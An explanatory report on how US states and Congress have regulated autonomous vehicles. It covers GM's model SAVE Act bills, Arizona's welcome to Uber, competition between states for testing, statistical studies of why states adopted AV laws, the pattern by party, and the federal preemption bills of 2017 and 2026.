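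In 2016 General Motors (GM) had its own template, Michigan's SB 996, known as the SAVE Act. It allowed only vehicle manufacturers to run fleets of vehicles without driving controls. Vision Systems Design's *Bill backed by GM would prohibit tech companies from testing autonomous vehicles* reports that GM had contributed to the draft. The restriction would have excluded Uber and Waymo, Google's former car project, since neither manufactured cars. Some carmakers feared they would be excluded too, because their vehicles still needed a driver ready to take over (*GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* (2017)).

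Waymo and Uber objected, and Michigan's legislature changed the text before the governor signed it in December. Accounts of the change differ. Vision Systems Design describes a new definition of "motor vehicle manufacturer" that included companies developing self-driving systems. According to The Drive's *GM backing bills that could block Uber, Waymo from testing self-driving cars*, technology companies could take part only if they partnered with a carmaker. Smith, the legal scholar who had watched Nevada's rules take shape, called the compromise poorly worded and said its effect was unclear.

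Early in 2017, legislators in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee introduced bills with the original restriction, without Michigan's compromise. The Illinois bill kept the original name and set a $10,000 fine for a first violation (Illinois General Assembly's *Safe Autonomous Vehicle (SAVE) Act*). Legislators in four states said that GM lobbyists had asked them to sponsor the bills, but GM's lobbyist Harry Lightsey said, "These bills aren't being introduced at GM's urging" (The Truth About Cars' *GM Lobbyist Says Company Doesn't Push Bills, Lawmakers Disagree*, 2017). Lightsey also told reporters that he knew of at least ten states where the language, which GM regarded as a model, was circulating (Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*).

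Lightsey made GM's argument on safety grounds, saying that an unsafe vehicle from any company could turn the public against all of them. Waymo replied that the bills were anticompetitive and would delay safer cars. The law firm WilmerHale also opposed the bills, noting that federal antitrust officials under both parties had warned states against barriers to new competitors "in the guise of safety".

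The template mostly failed. WilmerHale's *The SAVe Act* (2017) reports that only Michigan had enacted a version by April 2017, and also lists a bill in Oregon. Hubbard's list from that autumn includes no AV statutes from Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts or Oregon. Georgia and Tennessee did pass AV laws in 2017. Georgia's, at least, did not keep technology firms out for long, since Waymo now runs robotaxis in Atlanta.

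### What copying saves and what it costs

A state that borrows a definition avoids much of the expense and work of developing its own rules. Breslow had to shelve other projects to find the $200,000 Nevada needed to research and write its rules, and few state agencies employed anyone who understood the technology.

Shared terms also help vehicles that cross state lines. When states invent their own, they can cause confusion, as they did with truck platoons. Hubbard found that Georgia used the term "coordinated platoon", Arkansas and Florida used "driver-assistive truck platooning system", and Texas used "connected braking system". A trucking company's lawyers would have to check whether these terms mean the same thing.

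The drawback is that a definition decides which cars a law covers, and companies with a stake in the answer may have helped write it. Nevada's draft referred to driving without "active control and continuous monitoring" by a human. A court could read this to include a car that steers itself but still needs a person to watch the road. Florida and California wrote "or" instead of "and", so a car counts as autonomous only if it needs neither active control nor monitoring. That line is reasonable and matches the later distinction between driver assistance and higher automation. It also leaves supervised systems outside AV law, even if drivers come to rely on them heavily.

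The SAVE Act bills drew opposition because they threatened companies that had money and lobbyists. The list of excluded driver aids threatened no company, and Michigan's legislators were still copying it a decade later.

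## Competition between states for autonomous vehicle companies

The fear of losing a flagship company, which probably helped California's AV bill in 2012, can also affect how strict a state's rules are. An AV company needs public roads for testing, but it can choose among the states that allow it and truck a few test cars there in a day. A governor who wants jobs and a reputation for innovation can offer lighter rules. If the company moves, officials in the state it left may relax their own rules to win it back or keep others from following.

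If every state responds this way, they race to the bottom. Suppose two states want the same test fleet, which is worth $10 million to the state that gets it, and the company always chooses the state with lighter rules. Under light rules, the fleet would do $4 million of harm there, which strict rules would prevent. If both states are strict, each has an even chance of getting the fleet, worth $5 million on average. If one relaxes its rules, it gains $6 million after subtracting the harm, and the other gets nothing. The second state can regain its even chance by relaxing too, but that chance is now worth only $3 million. Both are worse off than when they were strict, and neither can gain by tightening its rules alone.

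This assumes that the company always chooses the state with lighter rules. The danger is smaller if the rules have less effect on its choice. If relaxing its rules raised a state's chance of getting the fleet only from 50 to 60 percent, that chance would be worth $3.6 million, less than the $5 million the state started with, so neither state would go first.

### Arizona's welcome

On August 25, 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order telling state agencies to support AV testing. A licensed employee or contractor of the company still had to monitor the car, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The order also created an oversight committee. The Arizona Department of Transportation announced the committee's members in *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*, which quoted Ducey as saying that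 policy had to adapt "to ensure we remain competitive in today's economy". The committee met only once, in August 2016, according to 12 News, a Phoenix television station.

Google chose the Phoenix area as its fourth test site in April 2016, after Mountain View, Austin and Kirkland, Washington (Fortune's *Google Is Expanding Self-Driving Car Testing to This City* (2016)). A spokeswoman told Fortune (2016) that the company chose the area to learn how its sensors handled dust, unusual vegetation and golf-cart crossings.

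Uber's reasons had more to do with regulation. On December 14, 2016, it began a pilot in San Francisco without a California testing permit. It argued that it didn't need one because its Volvos required a person to monitor them, and so were not autonomous under the legal definition that California had adapted from Nevada's. KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* (2017) reports that officials rejected this argument. Other companies with similar technology had obtained permits.

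Getting a permit would not have delayed Uber much. The head of the California DMV offered to help speed up a review that could take as little as three days, and twenty other companies already had permits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. Uber objected to having to file crash and disengagement reports, which were public.

Uber may have had poor performance to hide. In March 2018 the *New York Times*, as quoted by 12 News, reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were falling short of a target of 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo's averaged 5,600. These figures came more than a year after the quarrel, so they don't prove what Uber was thinking in 2016. Still, they show that an exemption from reporting can be worth most to a company whose cars perform badly, so it is risky for a state to offer one.

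California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars on December 21. Uber said it remained "100 percent committed to California" (Schneider (2016), in *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*), but the next day it trucked the cars to Arizona. Governor Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" and criticized California's bureaucracy, according to GBH (2018). The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required no special permits and said it hoped this would attract "even more companies" (*Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016).

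The move gave Arizona a passenger service and a great deal of publicity, but California did not relax its testing rule, and Uber later complied with it. Uber had already been testing in Arizona since August, when one of its executives notified the governor's office by email and asked for a "discreet" contact in the Phoenix police. After the move, it began carrying passengers there in February 2017. In March it accepted a California testing permit for two cars, becoming the 26th company with a permit.

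Ducey signed a second order on March 1, 2018, which set out how companies could operate cars with nobody inside. It introduced Arizona's system of self-certification (U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations*). The governor's announcement, carried by Yuma News Now, presented the order as a way to advance Arizona's national leadership. Phoenix New Times' *New Rules* called it the end of the "Wild West". Both descriptions are fair, since the order made driverless operation easier to plan and attached conditions to it.

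California's rules for driverless testing took effect a month later. The state would probably have issued them even without competition from other states, because its 2012 law had already required the DMV to write rules for AVs.

Later in March 2018 Ducey suspended Uber's tests, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, but he left the order in place. In 2021 the legislature turned the policy into a statute, by 59 votes to 0 in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813* also exempts vehicles that humans cannot drive from the rules on mirrors, windshields and wipers. Zoox later had to ask California for an exemption on two of those items. A state can therefore compete without making anybody less safe, by exempting driverless cars from rules that serve no purpose for them.

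### Michigan, Florida and Texas

Michigan's SAVE Act was an attempt to defend the state's existing car industry. The original bill was permissive for carmakers and restrictive for their rivals, so it doesn't fit well on a simple scale from strict to lax. Michigan's climate may now be attracting the companies the bill would have excluded. InsideEVs reports that Waymo has tested in the snow of the Upper Peninsula and picked Detroit as its first commercial market with regular ice and snow.

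Florida tried to attract AV companies early, with a 2012 law that permitted AVs. The state also exempted people operating AVs from its ban on using wireless devices while driving, much as Google had wanted Nevada to do. But Florida was not among the first states to get Waymo's robotaxis, which were carrying passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta before the company added Miami.

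Texas has been most successful at attracting self-driving truck companies. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, began daytime driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 and added night trips in August 2026. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Kodiak, another developer, hauls sand for oil fields in Texas and New Mexico. Regulation affected where these companies operated, since California banned heavy autonomous vehicles until April 2026. Within months of the ban ending, Aurora, Kodiak and a third company, Gatik, all held California permits. But Texas also offered long freight routes and local customers, such as the oil fields Kodiak supplies.

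### Where the companies went

The growth of testing in California after 2016 suggests that light rules did not decide where companies tested. The number of permit holders there more than doubled in three years, from 26 in March 2017 to 66 in February 2020, when they had 769 test vehicles registered in the state (The Verge).

| Year to November | Test miles in California | Companies with a permit to test with a safety driver |
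|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 500,000 | 50 (early 2018) |
| 2018 | More than 2 million | 48 filed reports |
| 2019 | About 2.8 million | 66 (February 2020) |
| 2020 | Nearly 2 million | 63 filed reports |
| 2022 | About 5.8 million | No figure |
| 2023 | 9.1 million | 38 (February 2024) |
| 2024 | 4.5 million | 31 (January 2025) |
| 2025 | More than 9 million | 36 (June 2026) |

The mileage comes from company reports to the DMV. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) gives the figures for 2017 and 2018, and those for 2019 and 2020 follow from its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021). The first permit count is from CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The source for 2022 and 2023 is the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle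 Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024).

The decline in California permits after 2020 looks more like an industry consolidating than companies leaving for easier states, because fewer companies were driving more miles. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that nine companies withdrew around 2024, but not whether they moved, merged or closed. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that the mileage totals exclude driving under deployment permits, so they understate activity. Arizona required no such mileage reports, so nobody can calculate each state's share of all testing.

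Waymo's fleet gives a better comparison between states. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from September that put more than 1,200 Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, more than 300 in Austin, and more than 200 each in Atlanta and Miami. On these figures, over half of Waymo's cars were in California, the state with the most demanding rules.

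Companies likely operate in California partly because San Francisco and Los Angeles are large and wealthy markets. Another likely reason is that their engineers are there, since a developer whose software changes every week presumably wants the cars near the people who write it. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles, was planning a service in Texas in 2020 but still tested in California, where it was based. The Greater Phoenix Economic Council puts supportive policy first among its region's attractions, ahead of education, but its job is to promote the region.

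Tesla is the main exception. It has reported no autonomous test miles in California since 2019 and only 562 since 2016, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. It has started driverless services elsewhere, including in Austin. Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles in California, so the state's sequence of permits was a much smaller obstacle for Waymo.

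Waymo's recent expansion was also mostly outside California. In February 2026 it announced service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026)). By September it had added Nashville, Tampa, Denver and San Diego, the only one of the eight cities in California. All eight are in states that allow deployment. Companies cannot deploy where the law forbids it, but an established company will accept strict conditions to reach a good market. The evidence fits this explanation better than a steady preference for lighter rules.

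### Why California did not have to match Arizona

A large market can raise standards elsewhere. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers did not want to lose California's buyers, and building one version of a car can be cheaper than building two, so a strict limit in one state can change the cars sold in others. Companies that have already paid to meet such a rule may also want other states to adopt it, because their competitors would then have to pay too.

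AV rules can only partly work this way. If Waymo improves its software to satisfy California, passengers in Phoenix benefit too. But many of California's requirements are procedures, such as permits and reports, that don't apply in other states. California's large market explains why the state could stay strict without losing companies, but it gives other legislatures little reason to copy those procedures.

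States have both loosened and tightened their rules. California's 2026 regulations allowed heavy autonomous trucks, as competing states already did, but also added mileage requirements. Texas had tightened its rules a year earlier.

### Unions and cities

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, has campaigned for laws that would require a human in every autonomous truck. The union argues that driverless trucks are dangerous and threaten its members' livelihoods. Under these "driver-in" bills, trucking companies would still have to pay a driver, which would remove most of the savings that attract them to autonomous trucks.

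Legislatures have passed some of the bills the union supports, but few have become law. Jenkins reports that the governors of California and Colorado, both Democrats, have twice vetoed such bills, and that others failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025. Alaska's House passed one unanimously in 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. Colorado's Jared Polis appealed to competition in his latest veto message, warning that the bill "risks preventing Coloradans from being on the cutting edge". Public opinion may be closer to the union's position. In a March poll published by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules, 85 percent of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with autonomous trucks.

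In August 2026 the California Teamsters sued the DMV over its new regulations, alleging that it had failed to evaluate the economic effects properly or allow enough public comment.

Opponents have an easier task in states that have not yet allowed driverless operation, because they only have to stop a bill. New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts still require AVs to have a safety driver, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*. New York allowed Waymo to test eight cars with safety drivers, but testing stopped when the permits expired on March 31, 2026. These states contain some of the country's most valuable taxi markets, so they have less need than Arizona did to bid for companies. Waymo will probably still want to enter New York City in five years, regardless of what Phoenix offers.

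This helps to explain why competition and labour have not pushed the states towards one level of regulation, and why they can leave one state open to autonomous vehicles and another closed for years. In Texas, the union would have to get a new restriction passed against companies that already have trucks, customers and employees there. In New York, the companies have to get the law changed, and the people who would lose their jobs can vote.

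Cities also disagree about AVs. In 2016 San Francisco's mayor supported the action against Uber, while a spokesman for the Phoenix mayor's office called Phoenix "an Uber-friendly city" (Thadani, in *Uber Moves Self-Driving Car Experiment to Arizona*). Washington, D.C., still requires a driver, but a compromise bill before its council would allow commercial AVs with a permit, cap their numbers and tax each mile they drive. The revenue would go to public transport and a worker support fund, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

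At a hearing in July 2026, AV companies generally supported the bill but objected to the caps and the tax. The bill's sponsor, Charles Allen, said he did not want the city to fall behind, but also saw an advantage in being a "second mover" that could learn from places where AVs already operated.

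## What statistics show about why states adopted autonomous vehicle laws

Uber's move to Arizona shows that one governor wanted AV companies, but it doesn't show whether the same motive led two dozen other states to pass AV laws. To study this, political scientists compare all the states, recording when each one adopted a law and checking whether adoption became more likely after its neighbours, rivals or political allies had acted.

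### The chance of adopting in a given year

The usual method is event history analysis, which Frances and William Berry brought into the study of policy diffusion in 1990 with an article on state lotteries. Each row of the data describes one state in one year. A state stays in the data while it has no law and drops out once it adopts one. The model estimates p, the probability that state i adopts in year t, given that it has not done so before:

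log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × N + c × R + d × A

N is the share of the state's neighbours that already have the law, R the share of its economic rivals, and A the share of its political allies. The term a covers the state's own traits, such as its income and population. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 for any values on the right-hand side. Software finds the coefficients that make the observed sequence of adoptions most probable.

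As an invented example, suppose that for a state a is −3, b is 2, c is 0 and d is 1. If no other state has the law, the log odds are −3 and the chance of adoption is 4.7 percent a year. Once half of the neighbours have the law, the log odds rise to −2 and the chance to 11.9 percent. If half of the state's political allies have it too, the chance is 18.2 percent. Rivals make no difference here because c is 0. Over five years, a yearly chance of 4.7 percent amounts to about 22 percent, and a yearly chance of 11.9 percent to about 47 percent.

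Coefficients estimated from real data can be larger. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) reports a neighbour coefficient of about 3 from a simplified model of lottery adoption, using data up to 2013. On that estimate, a state whose neighbours all had lotteries had about 20 times the odds of adopting one as a similar state whose neighbours had none.

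A positive coefficient for neighbouring states has several possible explanations. Officials in these states may learn from each other or compete for the same companies, or they may simply face similar traffic and weather. Researchers have not agreed on how to tell these explanations apart. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) reviewed 114 articles and found that they used the same indicator for different mechanisms, and different indicators for the same mechanism. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, read 79 articles on policy adoption in one political science journal and found that 30 had no measure of influence between states.

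### Which state followed which

A newer version of the model uses pairs of states, or dyads, instead of single states. *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister, 2008) explains how to build this version. Each pair has a potential sender of the policy and a potential receiver, and it appears twice so that each state takes both roles. The outcome is 1 if the receiver adopts a policy that the sender already had the year before, and 0 otherwise. For 2012, the pair with Florida as receiver and Nevada as sender scores 1, because Florida passed its AV law that year and Nevada had passed one in 2011, while the reverse pair scores 0.

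This method lets researchers include facts about the sender, the receiver and their relationship, such as whether the two states share a border, whether the same party governs both, and how well the sender's policy worked. Craig Volden introduced it to this field in 2006 with a study of children's health insurance. He found that states were more likely to move towards the programmes of successful states, as we would expect if states learn from each other. A similar test for AV laws would need a measure of success in each state, but most states that allow AVs have had too few on their roads to provide one.

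The outcome measures only whether two states became more alike. Gilardi and Füglister stress that influence itself is not observed. Yearly data can also miss influence between states that act in the same year. The AV laws of Florida and California share whole passages, but both states passed them in 2012, so the pair with California as receiver and Florida as sender scores 0.

The model can also indicate emulation where there was none. *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) demonstrates this with algebra and simulated data. Every later adopter appears to copy the earlier ones, even if it acted independently.

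The AV case shows how large the problem can be. Fifty states form 2,450 ordered pairs. At the start of 2012 only Nevada had an AV law, so only the 49 pairs with Nevada as sender could score 1, and the other 2,401 had to score 0. If researchers keep all the pairs, any trait that sets Nevada apart will seem to make a state more likely to be copied. For example, if they include rainfall as a variable, they might find that dry states appear more likely to be copied.

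Boehmke's solution is to keep only the pairs in which the receiver has an opportunity to copy the sender. This produced much more accurate results in his simulations.

### The case for learning

Robles and Mallinson (2024) applied the dyadic approach to AV laws in *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy in the American States*. They combined a statistical analysis of adoptions over time with 13 interviews with officials from 12 states, including several chief information officers, who oversee a state government's computer systems. They found "substantial evidence for interstate learning", aided by intergovernmental organizations and private companies.

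A state's own income per capita, ideology and economic uncertainty also influenced adoption. Penn State's *Lehigh Valley, Harrisburg professors win best research article award* reports the study's conclusion that learning, not competition, was the main driver of early adoption. Robles goes further in the article, saying "States don't compete". His explanation is that AVs cross state lines, so transport departments rely on each other and often work out policies together.

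This is the most direct statistical evidence on the causes of AV laws, and it conflicts with what some politicians have said. Arizona's governor openly courted companies that were unhappy in California. Mallinson, Robles and their colleagues had themselves noted that legislators often point to rival states. Route Fifty's *Self-driving cars aren't here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024) reported hopes that AV laws would bring jobs.

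Part of the conflict may come from whom the researchers interviewed. Chief information officers deal with technical questions and talk to their counterparts in other states. The people who recruit companies usually work for the governor or an economic development agency, and they would be more likely to describe competition. Officials also have reason to say they studied what other states had done, rather than admit they were afraid of losing a test track, because it sounds more responsible.

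The finding on economic uncertainty is also consistent with some competition between states. If uncertainty made states more likely to adopt the laws, this may be because lawmakers worried about their state's economy think it has more to gain from a new industry.

Robles seems to use "learning" to mean more than studying a law's results. He describes officials who came to understand the technology through contact with other governments and with companies. An official can learn from such contact how to define an automated driving system or set up a permit process without learning whether a given law prevents crashes. This would explain why researchers found so much learning even though legislators in 2012 had almost no results to learn from.

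It also matters who teaches the officials. The Google lawyer who helped with Nevada's rules probably improved officials' understanding of the cars, but a company that supplies information can also choose what to leave out. An official may sincerely report learning from a company in a meeting that an outsider would call lobbying.

The number of adoptions also limits what the statistics can show. A dyadic dataset can have thousands of rows, but if 20 states have adopted a law, the rows describe only 20 decisions to adopt. One unusual state affects dozens of pairs.

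### Studying a policy before it has finished spreading

Mallinson and Jansa cite the AV study, which Mallinson also co-wrote, as an example of the early research they warn about, done while a policy is still spreading. They took 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. For each policy, they estimated a model from the first few adoptions, then re-estimated it as they added later adoptions year by year.

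The coefficients for neighbours changed substantially while a policy had fewer than about 20 adopters, and then they levelled off. Tests of statistical significance, which check whether a result could easily be due to chance, were less stable. Only 22 of the 83 policies ever showed a significant effect of neighbours, and for some of them it did not last:

- For lotteries, the effect became significant in the second estimate and stayed that way.
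- For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant in the second estimate and then disappeared.
- For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, it was not significant at 30 adopters, became significant, lost significance again at 40, and regained it at 48.

Mallinson had a similar experience with medical marijuana laws. In 2018 he and a colleague found that these laws spread between ideologically similar states. When they repeated the study with more adoptions, they no longer found this pattern.

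The results probably change because early and late adopters act for different reasons. The first states tend to have more resources and wider contacts. Regional networks matter most early on, while pressure to conform, especially from ideologically similar states, grows later. An estimate from the early years can therefore be accurate only for the states that adopted first.

Twenty states had AV laws by late 2017, about the number at which the neighbour coefficients in Mallinson and Jansa's experiment began to stabilise. But the laws were changing, and a state's reasons for permitting a few test cars with safety drivers may differ from its reasons for permitting a driverless taxi service. So even if learning drove early adoption, that finding could be a poor guide to what the remaining states will do.

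### Geography and party

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, pooled 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, so their results don't depend on a single policy that is still spreading. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they checked whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would predict. Their measures of similarity included distance, population and economy, presidential vote, and party control of the state government.

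The measure runs from −1 to 1. If 16 states have adopted a policy and five of them are among a state's 15 nearest neighbours, about as many as chance would produce, the measure is 0.01. If ten of them are, it is 0.998. The scale is the same for every kind of similarity, so the coefficients are comparable.

| Similar states that had already adopted | Coefficient in an earlier decade | Coefficient in the 2010s |
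|---|---|---|
| Nearby states | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 |
| States with a similar population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 |
| States with a similar presidential vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 |
| States under the same party's control | No consistent effect before 2000 | 0.64 |

Since 2000, party has become more important than geography, which matters about as much as before. The party coefficient of 0.64 applies to states where one party holds the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature. For a state with a 5 percent yearly chance of adopting, moving from 0 to 1 on the party measure would raise the chance to about 9 percent, compared with about 7 percent for the same move on the geographic measure. Under divided government, adoption by other divided states did not predict whether a state would adopt.

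Legislators do not seem to be simply giving voters what they want, even though voters have also sorted by party. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' opinions and data on migration between states, the party coefficient barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55 for the 2000s and 2010s together, while the importance of geography fell by over a third. They also found that, after 1990, switching from divided to one-party government made a state about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that suited the new majority than one that suited the other party. Such a switch did not increase the adoption of neutral policies.

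These are averages over very different policies. The expansion of Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, followed party lines closely, while a uniform law on transferring property to minors spread with no obvious pattern. DellaVigna and Kim caution that their coefficients describe patterns, not causes, since a lobbyist working in several states could produce the same clustering as governments that influence each other. That caution applies to AV laws because Google and General Motors promoted them in several states.

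### Do AV laws follow party lines?

States under Republican, Democratic and divided control passed the first AV laws. Nevada had a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature in 2011. Republicans controlled Florida in 2012 and Michigan in 2013, and Democrats controlled California in 2012.

The pattern among states that allow deployment is now quite different. The table shows party control of state government in July 2026 for the 28 states that IIHS counted that month as allowing deployment.

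| Control of state government | Number of states | Allow deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 23 | 17 |
| Divided | 11 | 7 |
| Democratic | 16 | 4 |

About three quarters of the states under Republican control allow deployment, compared with one quarter of those under Democratic control. The four Democratic states that allow it are California, Colorado, New Mexico and Virginia, though Virginia has only its truck pilot. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is consistent with party having mattered in recent years.

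California is an exception because permission for driverless cars has not spread from there as the patterns of the 2010s would suggest. DellaVigna and Kim used those patterns to simulate the spread of a policy that began in California. The simulated policy spread mainly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. In fact, Utah and Arizona allow driverless cars to be deployed, while Washington, Oregon and most of the Northeast do not.

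Laws from 2025 show a weaker version of the party pattern. Stateline's *With more self driving cars on the road states put more rules* (2025) reported that Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia had enacted AV legislation that year, and Texas passed SB 2807. Republicans controlled Louisiana, Montana and Texas, while Arizona and Nevada had divided governments. Of the six other states with AV bills pending in August, Democrats controlled five (California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York), and Pennsylvania had a divided government. Some of these laws and bills add restrictions, so a count of them measures legislative activity, not approval of AVs.

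The party table is limited evidence of why states adopted AV laws. It uses party control in 2026, not at the time each state acted. Colorado, for example, passed its AV law in 2017 under divided government. Party also overlaps with geography, because many of the Republican states border each other in the South and on the Plains. Legislators from both parties can support a law even when adoption across states follows party lines, as in Arizona's nearly unanimous vote in 2021. The pattern may instead reflect weaker unions and fewer crowded cities in Republican states, and so fewer opponents of driverless cars.

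*Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper, concluded that AV legislation crosses party lines. It classified the 48 contiguous states by whether their AV legislation made a human backup driver optional, required one or left the matter unclear. Simple tests found no significant link between a state's political leaning and either its classification or what happened to its bills.

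These tests probably understate the role of party. The paper counts failed and pending bills as well as laws, and many of the bills that required a human driver had failed. A Republican state that rejected such a bill could be counted as requiring a driver. With 48 states divided among several categories, the tests could also miss a real difference.

The paper then trained ten machine-learning models to predict which states made the driver optional from 55 traits, such as income, freight and road deaths. The best model predicted poorly, but the paper still used it to rank the traits. One of the highest-ranked was the number of Democratic electoral college votes per million people in the 2020 presidential election. States with low values tended to make the driver optional. The paper interprets a low value as a sign of less intense partisanship, but nearly every state gives all its electoral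 votes to the winner, so a low value usually means that the state voted Republican. The result therefore supports the party pattern more than the paper's conclusion does.

States also tended to make the driver optional if they had low population density, little port traffic per person or many road deaths per person. The paper suggests that states with dangerous roads may see AVs as a way to make them safer. But a 2023 study by Alnajjar and colleagues, which the paper summarizes, found that places with more fatalities were less likely to allow AV testing. Road deaths per person are generally higher in rural states, many of which vote Republican, so the link between road deaths and driver-optional laws may only reflect population density and party.

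## Federal preemption fights over autonomous vehicles, and states overruling their cities

Party, geography and learning have left AV laws uneven across the fifty states, and Congress could settle the differences with one statute. Members have tried since 2017 to pass a law overriding state rules, but have so far failed. State legislatures have overridden their own cities much more easily.

### The bargain of 2017

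The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first SELF DRIVE Act by 54 votes to 0 in July 2017, and the full House passed it by voice vote on September 6. A month later the Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, but the full Senate never voted on it.

Both bills would have let manufacturers sell many more vehicles that did not meet federal design standards, such as cars without a steering wheel. The cap of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year would have risen in stages to 100,000 per manufacturer in the House bill and 80,000 in the Senate bill. In return, companies would have had to send NHTSA reports explaining how they had dealt with safety matters such as crash avoidance and cybersecurity, but NHTSA could not have made them wait for approval.

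The House bill would also have barred states and cities from having any law "regarding the design, construction, or performance" of these vehicles unless it was identical to a federal standard. Existing law, Section 30103, displaces state rules only where a federal standard exists, and NHTSA had none for how well a car drives itself. A state rule requiring AVs to pass a pedestrian-braking test might therefore have remained valid until NHTSA wrote its own standard, but the 2017 bill would have voided it immediately, even if NHTSA never wrote one.

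States would have kept their authority over licensing, registration, traffic, insurance and inspections, except where a rule was an "unreasonable restriction" on design, construction or performance. California could have defended its permits as licensing, but a company could have challenged them as an unreasonable restriction on performance, and a court would have had to decide which they were.

### Why the Senate bill died

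A bill that lacks broad support needs 60 votes and several days of floor time in the Senate, so a few determined opponents can seriously hurt its chances. In March 2018 five Democratic senators set out their objections to AV START. One objection, which trial lawyers were also pressing, concerned arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a trial. Passengers accept a company's terms when they install its app, and those terms may waive the right to go to court. The bill preserved suits for damages, but that would not have helped a passenger who had already waived the right to sue.

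Days later, Uber's test car killed the pedestrian in Tempe. The senators had already complained that the bill did too little for safety, and the crash made it harder to defend exempting tens of thousands of vehicles before there was any federal standard for how they drive.

Both bills already excluded vehicles above 10,000 pounds, a concession to the Teamsters union. This removed one reason to oppose the bills but postponed the question of trucks. AV START died at the end of that Congress, after its sponsors failed to attach it to a spending bill in December 2018.

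### The bill of 2026

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act on February 5, 2026, and it advanced five days later by 12 votes to 11. Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, attributes the vote to the Energy and Commerce Committee, but that committee has more than twice that many members. The vote must have been in its Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade, which the law firm Sidley identifies in *The BUILD America 250 Act* as the body that considered the bill.

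The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) differs from the 2017 clause. As introduced, the bill would preempt any state or local law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce of an AV whose manufacturer has prepared a safety case. It would also stop states from requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes to the state.

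| | House bill of 2017 | House bill of 2026, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Rules on design, construction or performance, unless identical to a federal standard | Bans on making, selling or introducing AVs that have a safety case, and state reporting of serious crashes |
| Traffic law, registration, insurance | States keep them, unless they unreasonably restrict the vehicle | States keep them |
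| Driver licensing | States keep it, on the same condition | Not on the list of powers that states keep |
| Suits for damages | Preserved | Preserved |
| What companies give NHTSA | A safety report | A safety case, if NHTSA asks for it |
| Relief from design standards | A much higher cap on exempt vehicles | No requirement for manual controls in vehicles that only a computer drives |

The reach of the 2026 clause is debatable. The Eno Center for Transportation, a research group, reads it as overriding state and local bans on deploying autonomous passenger vehicles. But the clause refers to making and selling vehicles, not operating them, and Waymo operates its robotaxis itself instead of selling them. New York could argue that its safety-driver requirement is a traffic law, which the bill leaves to the states. Waymo could answer that the requirement prohibits "in part" the introduction of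 its vehicles. California's permits would raise the same dispute. The missing reference to driver licensing would not by itself abolish any state licence, but states would lose an explicit defence.

The reporting clause is clearer. It covers crashes that kill or hospitalize someone, set off an airbag, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or lead to a tow. Manufacturers would report these to a new federal database instead of to states, along with their mileage each quarter for five years. State agencies could consult the database but would have to keep companies' confidential information secret. California would lose its direct reports of such crashes, though it could apparently still require reports of hard braking and of vehicles stuck in traffic.

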